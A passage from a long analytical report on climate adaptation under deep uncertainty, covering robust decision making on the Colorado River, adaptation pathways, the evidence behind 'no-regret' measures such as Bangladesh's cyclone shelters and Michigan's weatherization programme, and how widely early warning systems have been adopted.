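If 180 futures meet both conditions and the plan fails in 150 of them, coverage is 150/200, or 75%, and density is 150/180, or about 83%. Loosening the conditions would capture more of the failures, but usually more of the successes too. The analysts chose the thousand futures to span the range of possibilities and did not weight them by likelihood, so the density is not the chance that the plan will fail in a real drought.

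The department now knows what it has to protect against, so it might add a water-recycling plant and test the revised plan in the same futures and in new ones where it might fail. Hallegatte and colleagues describe this as a loop that continues until the remaining vulnerabilities are acceptable.

Finally, the analysts show what each version of the plan costs and how often it fails. They consider probabilities only at this step. Suppose the recycling plant is worth its cost if the chance of the dry, crowded future exceeds 15%. As with the sea wall, people who disagree about that chance can still vote the same way if their estimates are on the same side of the threshold.

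Robust decision making (RDM) is attractive under deep uncertainty mainly because people often find it easier to agree on what to do than on why. The method can't guarantee that there is a plan everyone can agree on, and Hallegatte and colleagues recommend it mainly where planners have many options to combine.

### Two meanings of "robust"

Analysts measure robustness in different ways, and their choice of measure can change which plan ranks first. Satisficing measures count the futures in which a plan meets a fixed standard, such as a limit on rationing. Regret-based measures are calculated from a plan's regret in each future. Minimax regret uses the largest value, while other versions use the average or ignore the most extreme few per cent.

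Hallegatte and colleagues' example of a forested river basin shows how the measures can conflict. In the table, each of their plus and minus signs again counts as one point.

| Plan | Like the past | Heavier rain, more logging | Less rain, same timber demand | Less rain, more forest planting | Largest regret | Futures scoring 2 or more | Futures scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
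| One medium-sized dam | 4 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Two smaller dams, some forest management | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| One small dam, much forest management | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

A planner who expects the future to resemble the past builds the medium-sized dam. One who uses minimax regret builds the two smaller dams. If the basin's residents need a score of at least 2, the single small dam is the best choice because it is the only plan that scores at least 2 in every future. If they need at least 3, the two smaller dams are again the best choice, though they score that high in only half the futures.

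The result of a satisficing analysis depends on where people set the standard, which can be low enough for every plan to pass or high enough for every plan to fail. The result of a regret analysis depends on which plans they compare. Adding a plan that outperforms all the others in one future increases their regret in that future, even though they perform as well as they did before.

A choice with low regret can also lead to a bad outcome. Hallegatte and colleagues describe a study in which engineers calculated the best size for a reservoir in northern Greece under each of 19 climate models. Under 17 of the models, the best reservoir was smaller than it would be in an unchanged climate, by as much as 23% if the engineers gave future generations the same weight as their own. By minimising the largest regret, they found a size that would never be more than 0.4% worse than the ideal one, provided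 that one of the models was right. But the value of the whole water system could fall by up to 30% even with the ideal reservoir, so the farms and industries that depended on the water remained vulnerable despite the robust choice of size. A minimum standard for their supply would have exposed the problem at once.

### The Colorado River

One of the most extensive uses of RDM was on the Colorado River, which supplies cities and farms across seven American states and Mexico. The U.S. Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river's main reservoirs, worked with the states for nearly three years on the *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012). RAND researchers helped the team find where the system was vulnerable.

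The team combined several sets of possible river flows with six demand scenarios and two assumptions about how the agency would run the big reservoirs after 2026, when the existing rules expire. The flows came from records, reconstructions of earlier centuries and climate models. The combinations produced 23,508 futures, each running from 2012 to 2060.

Much of the analysis turned on two kinds of failure. In the lower basin, the concern was that Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, would fall below 1,000 feet above sea level. In the upper basin, it was that the states upstream would let less than 75 million acre-feet flow down the river over ten years. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep, or about 1,230 cubic metres.)

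Scenario discovery showed that Lake Mead was vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and flow averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. The historical record already included such conditions, so the system could fail without further climate change. The upper basin's main vulnerability appeared only in futures with a declining supply.

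The agency had received more than 150 proposals for closing the gap between supply and demand. The team and its stakeholders grouped them into portfolios. In one they favoured reliable sources of water, and in another they favoured options that used less energy and did less environmental harm. A third contained every option in either of these, and a fourth contained only the options found in both.

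When the team simulated the largest portfolio, with every option starting as soon as possible, the share of years in which the system missed some of its goals fell from over 50% to as little as 5%, but some futures remained bad. The reliable portfolio protected Lake Mead better, while the environmental one did better for the upper basin, largely because it included a "water bank" to store conserved water there, so neither was more robust in every respect. By 2060 the portfolios would cost roughly $2 billion to $5 billion a year, or up to $7 billion under the climate models' projections.

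All four portfolios included a million acre-feet of extra conservation in towns, another million on farms, and power stations that needed less water for cooling. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges of the Coming 50 Years* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) also lists groundwater desalination among the options that consistently helped. Ocean desalination and water imports from other basins mattered mostly in the driest futures and would take longer to arrange.

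The recurring options look like good candidates for low-regret measures. However, an option could appear in all four portfolios only if it suited both the people who wanted reliability and those who wanted less environmental harm, so recurrence reflects agreement as well as performance. A measure that nobody opposes is easier to start, but recurrence doesn't prove that conservation would perform better than a more controversial option in most futures.

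The team also compared building everything at once with waiting for signs of trouble. In the simulations, a Lake Mead level of 1,040 feet combined with a five-year average flow of 13.35 million acre-feet gave about three years' warning that the lake might drop below 1,000 feet. Starting options only when such signals appeared cut the annual cost in 2060 by more than 25%.

### Adaptation pathways

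Planning around signals of this kind is the central idea of an adaptation pathway. The planner works out how much change each measure can withstand, and calls the point at which it stops working its threshold. The planner then arranges the measures in sequences, so that another is ready before the current one reaches its threshold. A trigger is the measured value at which work on the next measure must begin, and it has to come early enough to allow for the lead time, which includes design, permits and construction:

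trigger = threshold − (rate of change × lead time)

Suppose a town's sea walls work until the sea has risen 60 centimetres, and replacing them takes 20 years. If the sea rises 1 centimetre a year, the town must start when the rise reaches 40 centimetres. If it rises 2 centimetres a year, the town must start at 20 centimetres. If the town set its trigger at 40 centimetres and the sea rose at the faster rate, it would have only 10 years to replace the walls. Planners using a pathway therefore need a reasonable idea of how fast the sea could rise in the time it takes to put the next measure in place, but they don't need to forecast its level in 2100.

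The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which Britain's Environment Agency published in 2012, applies this idea to London. Walls, embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, protect the city from storm surges. The planners assessed how much sea-level rise each possible measure could handle, and arranged the measures into alternative routes through the century. The routes start with maintaining and improving the existing defences, and later steps include modifying the Barrier or building a new one if the sea rises far enough. The agency monitors the sea level and other indicators and reviews the plan periodically, so that it can bring decisions forward or postpone them depending on how fast the sea rises.

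Low-regret measures usually come first in a pathway. London has to maintain its walls under any forecast, and doing so gives the agency time to observe sea levels before it commits to a new barrier. Other early steps are worthwhile mainly because they keep a later choice open. Hallegatte and colleagues give the example of a government that buys land it has no immediate use for so that nobody else can build there.

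Suppose a town can buy the land for a future barrier for 5 million today. If the town eventually needs a barrier, building it on that land will yield a net benefit of 60 million, whereas the best scheme without the land will yield 40 million. The land is therefore worth 20 million if the town needs the barrier and nothing if it doesn't (assuming, for simplicity, that the town can't resell it). On average, the town gains from buying if the chance of needing the barrier is above 5/20, or one in four. The purchase fails the strict no-regret test because the town loses 5 million if it never needs the barrier, but most towns could afford that loss.

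An easy first step can also close off better ones. Hallegatte compares two things Paris could do before 2025, assuming its planners will know by then which climate to expect. The city could provide air conditioning only for vulnerable residents, or it could begin altering buildings and neighbourhoods to stay cool. Air conditioning for a few people is cheap, and it is enough if the climate becomes like that of Bordeaux. If it becomes like Cordoba's, however, the city will have lost fifteen years in which it could have changed its buildings, and it will face widespread air conditioning, high energy bills and expensive retrofits. Early alterations are the safer choice if Paris faces Cordoba's climate, but they are partly wasted if it faces that of Bordeaux. A planner who calls a first step "low-regret" should therefore count the cost of delaying other measures as well as the cost of the step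 itself.

Triggers can also be unreliable because natural variation can hide the underlying climate trend over a couple of decades. A few wet years may delay a step that a town needs, and a few dry ones may set off a step that it doesn't. The Colorado team looked for signals that came as early as possible while still predicting trouble reasonably well, and the earliest gave five years' warning. The Bureau of Reclamation acknowledged that the signals did not show when to start feasibility studies, permits or construction, which it would have to do well before any trigger. Some of the savings from waiting depend on paying for this preparation in advance.

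### What the methods depend on

Thousands of simulated futures can give a false sense of thoroughness, because if they all use the same model, they all omit whatever it omits. The Bureau of Reclamation acknowledged such gaps in its 23,508 futures. Its model did not include the Gila River, a major tributary, and could not represent the separate water rights of individual users in the upper basin. All of the demand scenarios also assumed that irrigated farmland would shrink, although the bureau acknowledged that some plausible futures should have had it growing as farmers responded to rising demand for food.

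Climate models can share an error too. The studies behind the IPCC's 2007 estimates of sea-level rise all misrepresented how ice sheets move, so the range of their results was not a fair guide to the real uncertainty. Hallegatte and colleagues advise planners to test projects against conditions outside the range of the models. This is sensible, but planners must still decide how far outside to go. In robust decision making (RDM), stakeholders and experts decide this through discussion. The outcome then depends on who attends, and a group with a strong interest in one result may argue for whichever worst case supports it.

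According to Hallegatte and colleagues, a full RDM analysis has taken between a few months and a year. It costs around $100,000 if a suitable model already exists and up to $500,000 if the analysts have to build one. That is little compared with the cost of a billion-dollar dam, but it could exceed the entire budget for a village's drains. A small council would probably do better with Hallegatte's five approaches and a few scenarios on paper.

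In one cheaper version, climate informed decision analysis, planners first ask what change in climate would make a project fail, and only then use climate models to judge how plausible that change is. This costs less than $100,000 with existing models and up to $200,000 without them. In 2010 officials from the countries of the Niger Basin used it to check a programme of water investments. At a workshop in Burkina Faso they agreed that they could accept a fall in performance of less than 20%. The analysts then compared the point of failure with 38 climate projections and found that climate change posed relatively little risk to the programme, so it did not need an expensive redesign.

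### Did the methods change decisions?

Methods for planning under deep uncertainty have changed how some public bodies choose measures. From 2007, an American and Canadian board reviewed the rules for releasing water from Lake Superior. It asked shipping companies, power producers, environmental groups and others which lake levels they could tolerate and for how long, rather than looking for the best plan under the most likely future. It focused its recommendation on the two plans that had performed best over a very wide range of climates, and advised monitoring the results and adjusting the rules. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, the Dutch government and flood managers in New Zealand have used adaptation pathways, and Costa Rica has used robust decision making (RDM) to evaluate its pledge under the Paris Agreement.

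These examples show that governments use the methods, but not that the methods reduced damage from floods or shortages. Much of the evidence also comes from people who developed the methods. Robert Lempert and Casey Brown, who co-wrote the World Bank paper with Hallegatte and others, are also its listed contacts for RDM and climate informed decision analysis. An independent comparison would need similar projects planned with and without the methods, and decades of weather to test them.

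The methods spread slowly on the Colorado River. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (Smith, Zagona and colleagues, 2022) dates the Bureau of Reclamation's interest in them to the 2012 study and describes further work since then. But a press article republished by the water blog Coyote Gulch (2025) describes the bureau's decision to bring them into negotiations over the river's future rules as recent and radical. Carly Jerla, who leads the bureau's long-term planning, said the earlier policies "weren't robust enough".

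The Colorado River's reservoirs, which hold about four years of average flow when full, were more than two-thirds empty by the time *Colorado River Insights, 2025* appeared. The report warned that the seven states' tradition of managing crises together might be breaking down. The 2012 analysis had identified prolonged low flows as the main danger to Lake Mead, so the shortage doesn't discredit it, and nobody can say how much lower the reservoirs would have been without it. But thirteen years after the bureau published a list of measures that helped in most futures, the basin was still short of water. Analysts can show the states which rules would fail and under what conditions, but the states still have to agree on who will take less water.

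## Did measures called no-regret deliver the benefits claimed for them?

The Colorado River portfolios did well in simulations, so their benefits are forecasts, which planners make before anyone carries out the measures. Researchers estimate measured benefits afterwards, from what actually happened. They still need a comparison, because nobody can observe how many people would have died in a storm, or how much gas a house would have burned, without the measure. In Bangladesh, deaths from cyclones have fallen enormously, but researchers can't say how much each precaution contributed. In Michigan, a randomised trial found that the savings from home insulation and similar work were far below the forecast.

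Official claims that a protective measure returns several dollars for every dollar spent are usually forecasts, and assumptions that look minor can change them a great deal. Suppose a stricter building code adds $2,000 to the price of a house and prevents $40,000 of damage whenever a severe storm hits. If such a storm comes once a century on average, the code prevents an average of $400 of damage a year. Forecasters add up these savings over the life of the house, say 50 years, and discount the later ones because people value money less the longer they must wait for it.

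| Frequency of severe storms | Discount rate | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | 3% | 5.1 |
| Once in 100 years | 7% | 2.8 |
| Once in 250 years | 3% | 2.1 |
| Once in 250 years | 7% | 1.1 |

If builders also skip half of the required work but charge for all of it, the last figure drops below 0.6. These numbers are invented, but anyone making a real forecast has to make the same choices. Researchers could measure the benefit by comparing storm damage to houses built shortly before and shortly after the code took effect. They would need a severe storm, so a code can go untested for decades.

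### Cyclones in Bangladesh

Bangladesh lies at the head of the Bay of Bengal, where cyclones push storm surges over a low and crowded coast. After the Bhola cyclone of 1970, the government and the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society founded the Cyclone Preparedness Programme. *Building Resilience from the Grassroots* (Haque, Haider and colleagues, 2022), written partly by the programme's staff, reports that it had 76,000 volunteers, about half of them women. The volunteers go through villages with megaphones and sirens, and help frail or disabled people reach a shelter.

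Bangladesh also built defences. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, count 1,500 shelters before 2007, each with room for up to 5,000 people, and about 4,000 kilometres of coastal embankments. They report that deaths fell more than a hundredfold, from 500,000 in the 1970 cyclone to 4,234 in Cyclone Sidr in 2007.

Estimates of the earlier death tolls vary widely. *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people* gives 300,000 for 1970, while the account of the volunteer programme gives more than a million.

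| Cyclone | Category (1 to 5) | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 3 | 300,000 to over 1,000,000 |
| Gorky, 1991 | 4 or 5 | 139,000 to over 300,000 |
| Sidr, 2007 | 4 | 3,406 to 4,234 |

The fairest comparison is probably between the storms of 1991 and 2007. *Why relatively fewer people died?* (Paul, 2009) treats them as similar in magnitude and gives about 140,000 deaths for the first and 3,406 for the second, a roughly 41-fold drop.

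Better forecasts can't explain all of this, because people on the coast had received warnings before. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* (Alam, 2026) describes a cyclone in 1985 that killed 11,000 people despite timely alerts. Warnings also went out in 1991, but many people distrusted them, feared thieves would rob their empty homes, or had no shelter to go to. Flooding left only two in five shelters usable. By 2007 the whole chain from the forecast to a safe building had improved, and warnings alone might have saved far fewer people.

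Some of the fall in deaths was luck. Paul credits the early warnings, evacuation and embankments, but also how long Sidr and its surge lasted, when and where it made landfall, and the varied coastal ecology. Sidr struck the southwest, where the Sundarbans mangrove forest shields part of the coast. Tariqul Islam, a geographer at Bishop Grosseteste University in England, points out that every severe cyclone after 1991 came ashore either there or west of the Bangladeshi border. He expects a similar storm on the central or eastern coast to kill more people.

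Bangladeshis also became richer and more literate over the same decades, which probably helped them understand warnings and build stronger houses. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues acknowledge that there is no scientific evidence on the precise effect of the shelters, embankments or awareness campaigns, but they suggest that these measures have saved millions of lives. That seems too high, because they count about 718,000 cyclone deaths in Bangladesh in fifty years, and saving millions would have meant preventing several more disasters on the scale of 1970.

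The case for the measures doesn't depend on that claim. Even if they account for only a tenth of the difference in deaths between the 1991 and 2007 cyclones, they saved more than 13,000 lives in a single storm. The volunteers are unpaid, and many shelters serve as schools in ordinary weather. Severe cyclones were already hitting the coast, so the benefit doesn't depend on further climate change. This is strong evidence for calling the package no-regret, but not enough to calculate a reliable benefit per dollar or to decide whether the next dollar should go to a shelter or an embankment.

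The measures also work only if people use them. Alam interviewed 362 older heads of household near the coast and found that many still prefer to stay at home or go to a sturdy building nearby. Past false alarms are one reason people ignore warnings, so an unnecessary evacuation may reduce the benefit of the next warning, in addition to the lost day's work. Livestock are another reason. The government built raised mounds to keep animals above the surge, but people seldom used the isolated ones because they were too far away. Mounds combined with shelters worked better.

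### Comparisons between countries

Six months after Sidr, Cyclone Nargis killed more than 140,000 people in neighbouring Myanmar. Forecasters abroad had warned of the storm several days ahead, but according to Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, the information spread poorly and local authorities did little to prepare. The contrast suggests that organised evacuation saves many lives, though the storms hit different coasts and a comparison of two countries can't rule out other explanations.

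*The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* compares many countries with and without health warning systems that use climate information. Between 2000–09 and 2014–23, death rates from floods and storms fell by 73% in countries with these systems and by 21% in those without them.

The warnings may not account for the whole gap, because governments that run such systems may also have better hospitals, roads and housing. The study also relies on what governments reported to the World Health Organization in 2021 about their own systems, and a single disaster like Nargis can dominate a country's death rate for a decade. The result is what one would expect if warnings work, but a government can't use it to predict how many deaths a new system would prevent.

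Heat-health plans, which combine forecasts with help for people at risk, are hard to evaluate for similar reasons. France adopted a plan after the deadly heat wave of 2003. If fewer people die in a later heat wave, the plan may have helped, but so may milder weather, new air conditioners, or people's memory of the last disaster. Researchers can use the relationship between temperature and deaths before the plan to estimate how many people would have died without it. Compared with actual deaths, this gives a measure of the plan's benefit, but that measure still includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

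### The energy savings that engineers forecast

Energy efficiency was the original no-regret measure. The IPCC's 1995 estimate of free savings was a forecast, and by 2001 forecasts disagreed about whether large emissions cuts would cost anything. The IPCC's *National and Regional Cost Studies Assuming Large Potentials for Efficiency Gains* reports studies by American national laboratories in which the United States could meet its Kyoto Protocol target and save between $7 billion and $34 billion. The government's energy statistics agency projected a loss of 1.7% to 4.2% of GDP. Canadian researchers ran the same model with and without certain efficiency measures, and found that meeting Canada's target would cost $20 billion without them but save $26 billion with them.

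Economists use the term "energy efficiency gap" for the difference between the investments that would apparently save people money and those people actually make. One explanation is that markets fail. For example, a tenant pays the heating bill but the landlord chooses the boiler, or a family can't borrow the money for insulation. Another is that engineers overlook costs. Finding a reliable builder takes time, new equipment may need more maintenance, and people may prefer a less efficient product. Efficiency can also lead people to use more heat or drive further because heating and driving become cheaper, which is called the "rebound effect".

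The IPCC noted that some programmes to reduce electricity use had achieved significant gains despite these obstacles. But the simplest explanation for the gap, that the equipment might save less energy than engineers predicted, received less attention. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) cites a survey which found that regulators in 81% of American states with significant efficiency programmes counted savings using engineering estimates made in advance, so an official report of energy saved in those states could be a forecast.

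### The Michigan trial

Fowlie and colleagues tested the Weatherization Assistance Program, the largest home efficiency programme in the United States. It pays for insulation, draught-proofing and new furnaces in the homes of poor families. An auditor enters details of the house into a computer model, and the programme funds only measures that the model predicts will save at least a dollar for every dollar spent. Every measure in the trial had therefore been forecast to be no-regret.

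The researchers couldn't refuse anyone a place in a federal programme, so they randomly chose a quarter of about 34,000 eligible households and encouraged them to apply. Field staff made almost 7,000 initial visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, and helped people with the paperwork. Participation rose from less than 1% to about 6%, at a cost of more than $1,000 for each completed home. This was a very low rate for free work worth about $5,000, though the application was long and difficult.

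The researchers compared everyone they had encouraged to join with everyone they hadn't, whether or not they joined. In round numbers, if average energy use is 1% lower in the encouraged group, and 5% of its households joined because of the encouragement, those households must have saved about 20% on average. This method avoids comparing people who chose to join with people who didn't, since the two groups may differ in many other ways.

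The table gives results for the households that joined because of the encouragement. (A million British thermal units, or MMBtu, is about 293 kilowatt-hours.) The returns are based on an assumed lifetime of 16 years for the improvements.

| | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved per year | 56 MMBtu | 17 MMBtu |
| Money saved per year | $653 | $232 |
| Annual return for a household that paid for the work | 11.9% | −2.3% |
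| Annual return for society | 3.1% | −7.8% |

The work cost $4,585 per home on average, excluding programme overheads and recruitment. Savings of $232 a year would total about $3,700 over 16 years, less than the cost even without discounting. At a 6% discount rate, the savings were worth $2,349, about half the cost.

The 20% estimate has a wide margin of error, from roughly 4% to 36%. At the top of that range, the savings would come close to covering the cost but would still be far below the forecast. The researchers also compared households that received the work with others that applied but did not receive it. This comparison, which was more precise though not randomised, gave savings of only 8% to 10%.

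The rebound effect didn't explain the shortfall in savings. Surveyors measured temperatures in homes on cold days and found no clear difference between those with the improvements and those without. Any extra warmth was worth at most about $2 a year to a household. The computer model seems the likelier cause. It overestimated how much gas the homes were using before the work began by more than 25%, which would also lead it to overestimate how much gas insulation could save.

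The return for society is worse than the household's because gas costs much less to supply than families pay for it. The wholesale price was $3.73 per MMBtu, while Michigan households paid $10.46, partly to cover the fixed costs of pipelines. Fowlie and colleagues therefore valued the savings at wholesale prices. Using the measured savings and a 3% discount rate, they estimated that avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide cost $201, after subtracting the value of the saved energy and cleaner air.

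With the savings the engineers had forecast, avoiding a ton of emissions would still have cost $38. The US government valued avoiding a ton at about that much, so on paper the programme broke even. But the IPCC's 1995 definition of no-regret excludes the benefit of avoiding emissions, so the programme would have failed that test even if the engineers had been right, although higher gas prices could have changed the result.

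### Replies to the trial

NASCSP, an association of the state officials who administer the programme, called the study "seriously flawed" and said it didn't give a balanced account of the benefits. The association has an obvious interest in the outcome, but it is right that lower energy bills aren't the only possible benefit. A less draughty house can feel more comfortable at the same temperature, and the trial put no value on that added comfort.

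The verdict on the programme could depend on one estimate of its health benefits. According to Fowlie and colleagues, an evaluation for the Department of Energy claimed that the average home gained nearly $5,000 in reduced risk of death. Adding this to the measured energy savings would raise the benefit from about half the cost to about 1.6 times the cost. The health benefit may be real, but the estimate isn't reliable. The evaluators asked families whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot, then used a series of assumptions to convert the answers into deaths. Fowlie and colleagues object that the evaluation didn't test whether the result was statistically significant, and that it left out the harm from higher levels of radon and formaldehyde in the sealed homes.

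Another possible objection is that the trial took place while the government was rapidly expanding the programme with economic stimulus money, which might have led to careless work. The researchers found no link between a contractor's experience and the share of forecast savings its work achieved, although their measure of experience was imperfect. They also found that the work cost no more than similar jobs in a Wisconsin programme for the general population.

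The estimates changed somewhat between drafts. The working paper that the association was replying to, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015), put forecast savings at 2.5 times actual savings and the social return at −9.5%. In the 2018 version, forecast savings were more than three times actual savings and the social return was −7.8%.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that other energy-efficiency measures fell short as Michigan's did. In the Wisconsin programme, measured gas savings were 29% of the forecast, and the return for society was again negative. Fowlie and colleagues also cite studies of building energy codes in California and of an appliance replacement scheme in Mexico that found savings well below predictions.

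Some efficiency measures may still pay for themselves, because the Michigan figure is an average for a bundle of work. Attic insulation, for example, might save more than it costs in a house where a new furnace doesn't. But if actual savings are typically about a third of the forecast, a forecast that savings will slightly exceed costs is weak evidence that a measure will pay for itself. Its forecast savings would need to be about three times its cost for it to break even.

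One remedy is to measure results routinely and use them to correct the model. Another is to change what contractors are paid for. Fowlie and colleagues note that contracts in this industry don't penalise contractors who fail to deliver the promised savings. A programme could hold back part of the payment until the gas bills arrive, though it would have to adjust for cold winters and changes in the household.

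### Protection that attracts people into danger

A measure can work as its engineers promised and still lead to greater losses. One example is the levee effect. A levee, an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it, stops the frequent floods, so the land seems safe and people build there. When a flood eventually overtops the levee, it destroys more than it would have before people built there.

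Suppose a levee stops ordinary floods but not extreme ones, and costs 0.6 million a year to build and maintain. The figures in the table are invented and in millions.

| | Loss in an ordinary flood (10% chance a year) | Loss in an extreme flood (1% chance a year) | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 10 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Levee, same houses | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Levee, three times as many houses | 0 | 150 | 1.5 |

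If no houses are added, the levee prevents losses of 1 million a year and easily covers its cost. After the town grows, losses return to their old level and the town is still paying for the levee. If climate change then doubles the chance of an extreme flood, the average loss is 3 million a year, compared with 2 million if the town had never built the levee or grown. A planner who counted only the original houses would have called the levee no-regret.

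The new houses behind the levee also have value, since people may have good reasons to live by the river. A family that understands the risk and pays for it may still be better off there. The harm comes when people don't know the risk, or expect the government to rescue and compensate them. *Designing Climate Change Adaptation Policies* (Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis, 2011) warns that public protection can encourage riskier behaviour in this way, which economists call moral hazard. Ho Chi Minh City may be an example, since people settled where its new flood works made the land seem safe.

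Governments can respond by limiting building behind a levee, publishing maps of what would flood if it failed, or making sure insurance premiums reflect the risk. Flood protection needn't end in disaster. Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis contrast New Orleans, where the authorities mainly reacted to each catastrophe and the next one was worse, with the Netherlands, where planning ahead has kept flood risk under control for more than half a century.

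Defences also make people dependent on maintenance. After Cyclone Amphan damaged an embankment in southwestern Bangladesh in 2020, the tide flooded homes behind it twice a day. A forecast overstates the net benefit of an embankment if it includes the cost of building it but not of repairing it after storms.

### Preparing for the wrong weather

A measure that suits today's weather can also fail as the climate changes. Ranger and Garbett-Shiels (2011), in *How can decision-makers in developing countries incorporate uncertainty about future climate risks*, distinguish three forms of maladaptation. Under-adaptation means doing nothing or too little. Over-adaptation means preparing for a change that doesn't come, and their example is a sea defence built for a four-metre rise. Incorrect adaptation means making changes that turn out to be useless or harmful. No-regret measures protect fairly well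 against over-adaptation but less well against under-adaptation, especially if planners test them only against past weather.

A cyclone shelter in Bangladesh typically has its first floor about 3.7 metres above the ground. If a surge is 3.5 metres deep, everyone on that floor stays dry. If the sea has risen by half a metre, the same storm could bring 4 metres of water and flood the floor. The shelter may have saved many lives by then, so it was still worth building. But people who have learned to trust it may be in more danger than if they had gone further inland.

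Saving water is worthwhile on its own, but it can have a similar drawback if the water saved goes to new demand. Suppose a city cuts its water use from 100 units a year to 80 by repairing pipes and replacing wasteful taps, then allows new housing until demand is back at 100. In a drought, it will be as short of water as before, and it will find it harder to cut back because it has already made the easy savings.

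Ranger and Garbett-Shiels recommend flexibility as the main remedy, along with checking decisions that will last for decades against future conditions. For example, a shelter could have foundations strong enough to carry another storey, and the city could keep some of the saved water in reserve instead of promising all of it to new homes. Both precautions require giving something up, so they may turn a no-regret measure into a low-regret one.

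### Who gains and who loses

The no-regret test adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a measure can pass while leaving some people worse off. If an embankment saves the town on one side of a river 10 million and causes 4 million of extra flooding on the other side, its net benefit is 6 million. The people on the flooded side would hardly call it no-regret. A stricter test would require a net benefit for each group in every future:

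NB(a, s, g) ≥ 0 for every future *s* and every group *g*

Few large projects would pass this test unless the winners compensated the losers. The town could pay its neighbours 5 million and both sides would gain. But a government that relies on the possibility of compensation should make sure someone actually pays it.

The Michigan programme moved costs between groups less visibly. When a family used one MMBtu less gas, it saved about $10 but society saved less than $4. Much of the difference was the family's contribution to the fixed costs of the gas network, which other customers then had to cover. That part was a transfer, and counting it as a saving to society makes the programme look better than it is. Voters might still approve of the transfer, since the families were poor.

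Bangladesh's cyclone measures are unusual because women gained the most from them but are still in the greatest danger. *Lived-Experience of Women's Well-Being in the Cyclone Shelters of Coastal Bangladesh* reports that women made up 93% of the dead in the 1991 cyclone and almost 83% in Cyclone Sidr in 2007. Combined with Paul's totals, these shares imply that deaths fell by a factor of about 46 among women and about 17 among men, though almost five women still died in Sidr for every man.

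Many women left late or not at all because it was customary for them to stay indoors, care for children and old people, and keep away from men outside the family. Some avoided the shelters for lack of privacy or fear of harassment. A shelter's average benefit is a poor guide to how much it helps these women, who may live close to one and still be unable to use it. The Cyclone Preparedness Programme has recruited women as half of its volunteers, partly to reach women like these. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues recommend replacing large shelters with a dense network of small, sturdy buildings within two kilometres of people's homes. Alam proposes cyclone-resistant housing so that fewer families have to leave home.

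## Were low-regret adaptation measures adopted, and what held them back?

Bangladesh spent decades building shelters and recruiting volunteers. Many other countries now have at least part of such a system. By November 2026, 136 countries had reported that they could warn people of several kinds of hazard, and nearly nine in ten had some national plan for adaptation. But developing countries receive only a small fraction of the money they are likely to need, and few governments can show that their measures have reduced harm.

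Official records seldom use the label "low-regret", which makes adoption hard to measure. A ministry that widens a drain will probably file the work under roads, and a water company that repairs its pipes may not be thinking about the climate. The practical approach is to track the spread of measures that planners usually consider low-regret, above all early warning systems, although this misses useful work that governments do under other names.

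Counting everything labelled "adaptation", by contrast, would overstate how much adaptation took place. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) examined 111 investments by 13 funds and facilities. According to Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered*, only 15 had a strong climate adaptation rationale, while 75 treated resilience as a secondary benefit and 21 had no direct adaptation focus. The 75 may include some good low-regret measures, such as slightly larger drains on a new road whose main purpose is transport, but the 21 are harder to defend as adaptation.

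### Plans, actions and results

People use "adopted" for measures that a government has planned, funded or finished, and for those that have reduced harm. A measure can reach one of these stages without reaching the next, and there is less evidence about each later stage.

UNEP's 2025 review found that 172 of 197 countries had a national adaptation plan, strategy or policy, and that only four had not begun one, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. However, 36 countries had outdated plans, which leaves about seven in ten with a current one. An outdated plan can do harm, because officials may build for conditions that no longer exist.

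Much less is known about implementation and its results. The 2025 review drew on progress reports from almost 100 countries under the Paris Agreement, according to LSE's *Global progress on adaptation implementation chapter in UNEP’s Adaptation Gap Report 2025*. The countries listed more than 1,600 actions. But 75% of the information they gave concerned climate hazards, priorities and intentions rather than implementation and its results, according to LSE's *Adaptation does not keep pace with increasing climate impacts*. Most reports also did not consistently link actions to plans or particular risks.

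The New Indian Express' *World 'running empty' on climate finance promise* gives a different breakdown, with nearly three-quarters of the information covering direct outputs, 16% outcomes and 12% effects on resilience. For example, training 500 officials to issue flood warnings is an output. If villages then get their warnings six hours sooner, that is an outcome, and if fewer people drown in a similar flood, that is an effect on resilience.

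The two breakdowns add up to far more than 100%, so they can't describe the same information. The second probably covers only the quarter that dealt with implementation and results. If so, about 3% of everything the countries reported (12% of 25%) dealt with whether people had become safer.

The other actions haven't necessarily failed. Many are recent, and a cyclone shelter may stand for years before its first severe storm. The 1,600 reported actions are evidence of activity, but nobody can estimate from them how many lives were saved or how much damage was prevented.

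### How far early warnings have spread

Adoption is better documented for early warning systems, which the UN's disaster agency (UNDRR) and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) count each year. allAfrica's *From Japan to Rwanda, Early Warnings Are Saving Lives* reports that in the 2026 count, 136 countries (70% of the total) had a system covering several hazards, including 17 added since March 2025. Europa Press' *El 70% de los países tiene sistemas de alerta temprana* puts the increase since 2015 at 143%, which implies that about 56 countries had such a system then.

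Probably few protective measures have spread so fast, but the count includes any country that reports some capability of this kind, even if its warnings don't yet reach most of its people. By June 2026, only 38 countries had a fully working system for sending an alert to every mobile phone in a chosen area, and 17 more were close to finishing one. Sirens, radio and volunteers with megaphones can do the same job, as they do in Bangladesh, so the number of countries with effective warnings is probably between 38 and 136.

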